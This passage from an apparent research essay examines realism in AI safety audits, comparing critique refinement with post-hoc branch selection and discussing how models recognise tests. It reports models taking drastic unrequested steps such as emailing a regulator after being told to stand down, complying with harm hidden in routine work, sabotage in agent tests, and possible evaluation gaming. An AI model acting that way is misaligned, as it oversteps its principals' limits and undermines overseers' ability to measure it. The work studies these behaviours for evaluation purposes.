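| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are clear, but the audits remain easy to spot, especially for the stronger models. The same model helps choose the auditor's actions and later judges the result, so part of the gain may reflect what that model tends to rate as realistic. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, a small study of ten audit transcripts, gives another reason for caution about the measure.

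*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more realistic user messages did not make whole audits harder to recognise, and attributed this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations. Harmful content can't be the whole explanation, because when Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, no single method reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Simulator errors may partly explain these low win rates.

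### Realism can remove the severe cases

Kissane and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude models often misclassify real harmful situations as tests. A filter that uses a model's realism ratings to remove apparent tests may therefore remove situations because they are severe, even when they are not especially rare. For example, people do write to chatbots in a crisis, and some employees do come across fraud.

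Critique refinement had an effect of this kind on GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of that model's worrying behaviour was drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The trigger was a combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never produced that combination, and the model's average score for worrying behaviour fell. A tester who saw only those audits could wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 doesn't take such steps.

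With Sonnet 4.6, the score rose, and the demand for realism exposed failures that cruder scenarios had missed. Ordinary audits tended to make the harm obvious, and the model refused. The refined audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and the model complied more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning.

A lower score in a more realistic test is hard to interpret. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The agents may have misbehaved in the less realistic tests because the scenario looked artificial, or because it nudged them more. Ahlqvist and colleagues also say that current models rarely appear to game evaluations, so the case for realism depends partly on what later models might do.

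### Filtering during the search or rating afterwards

In effect, Ahlqvist and colleagues also directly compared critique refinement, which rejects unrealistic actions during the audit, with selecting a branch afterwards. For the second method, they gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try other branches.

For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, selecting a branch afterwards brought no detectable gain over an ordinary audit. But on all three models, the most worrying branch showed more worrying behaviour than the refined audits, though it was much less realistic. The comparison isn't quite even, because the selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may have revealed that they were audits, and the longer audits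 cost only 59% to 81% as much as critique refinement.

Rating changes after the test can only identify realistic ones that the search has already produced. This was practical in the terminal study because AGNI's rules and instructions had already excluded most of the nonsense. There, 72% of changes were rated 4 or 5 for plausibility, so a tester has to build about 1.4 changes for each believable one. If only 1% were believable, the tester would have to build 100, and an unrestricted search at the crosswalk would be closer to that.

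In return, rating afterwards keeps every failure. A penalty applied during the search fixes the weight of realism before anyone has seen a result, and changing that weight usually means searching again. With a list of rated failures, the tester can move the threshold, ask a second judge, or raise a rating when an incident report shows that a supposedly contrived fault has happened. A severe failure with a low rating stays on the list, so a person can consider whether it could occur. Because the search never receives the judge's ratings, it also can't learn to exploit the judge, as it can under StressSim's validity penalty.

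Realism ratings still need a baseline. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditor continue from real agent sessions, then compares each continuation's win rate with that of the session it came from. Some of the real transcripts used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a transcript as a test. If a judge picks the original session as the more realistic only 30% of the time, a continuation that also scores 30% is no less realistic by this measure, though the score alone would suggest that the simulation had failed.
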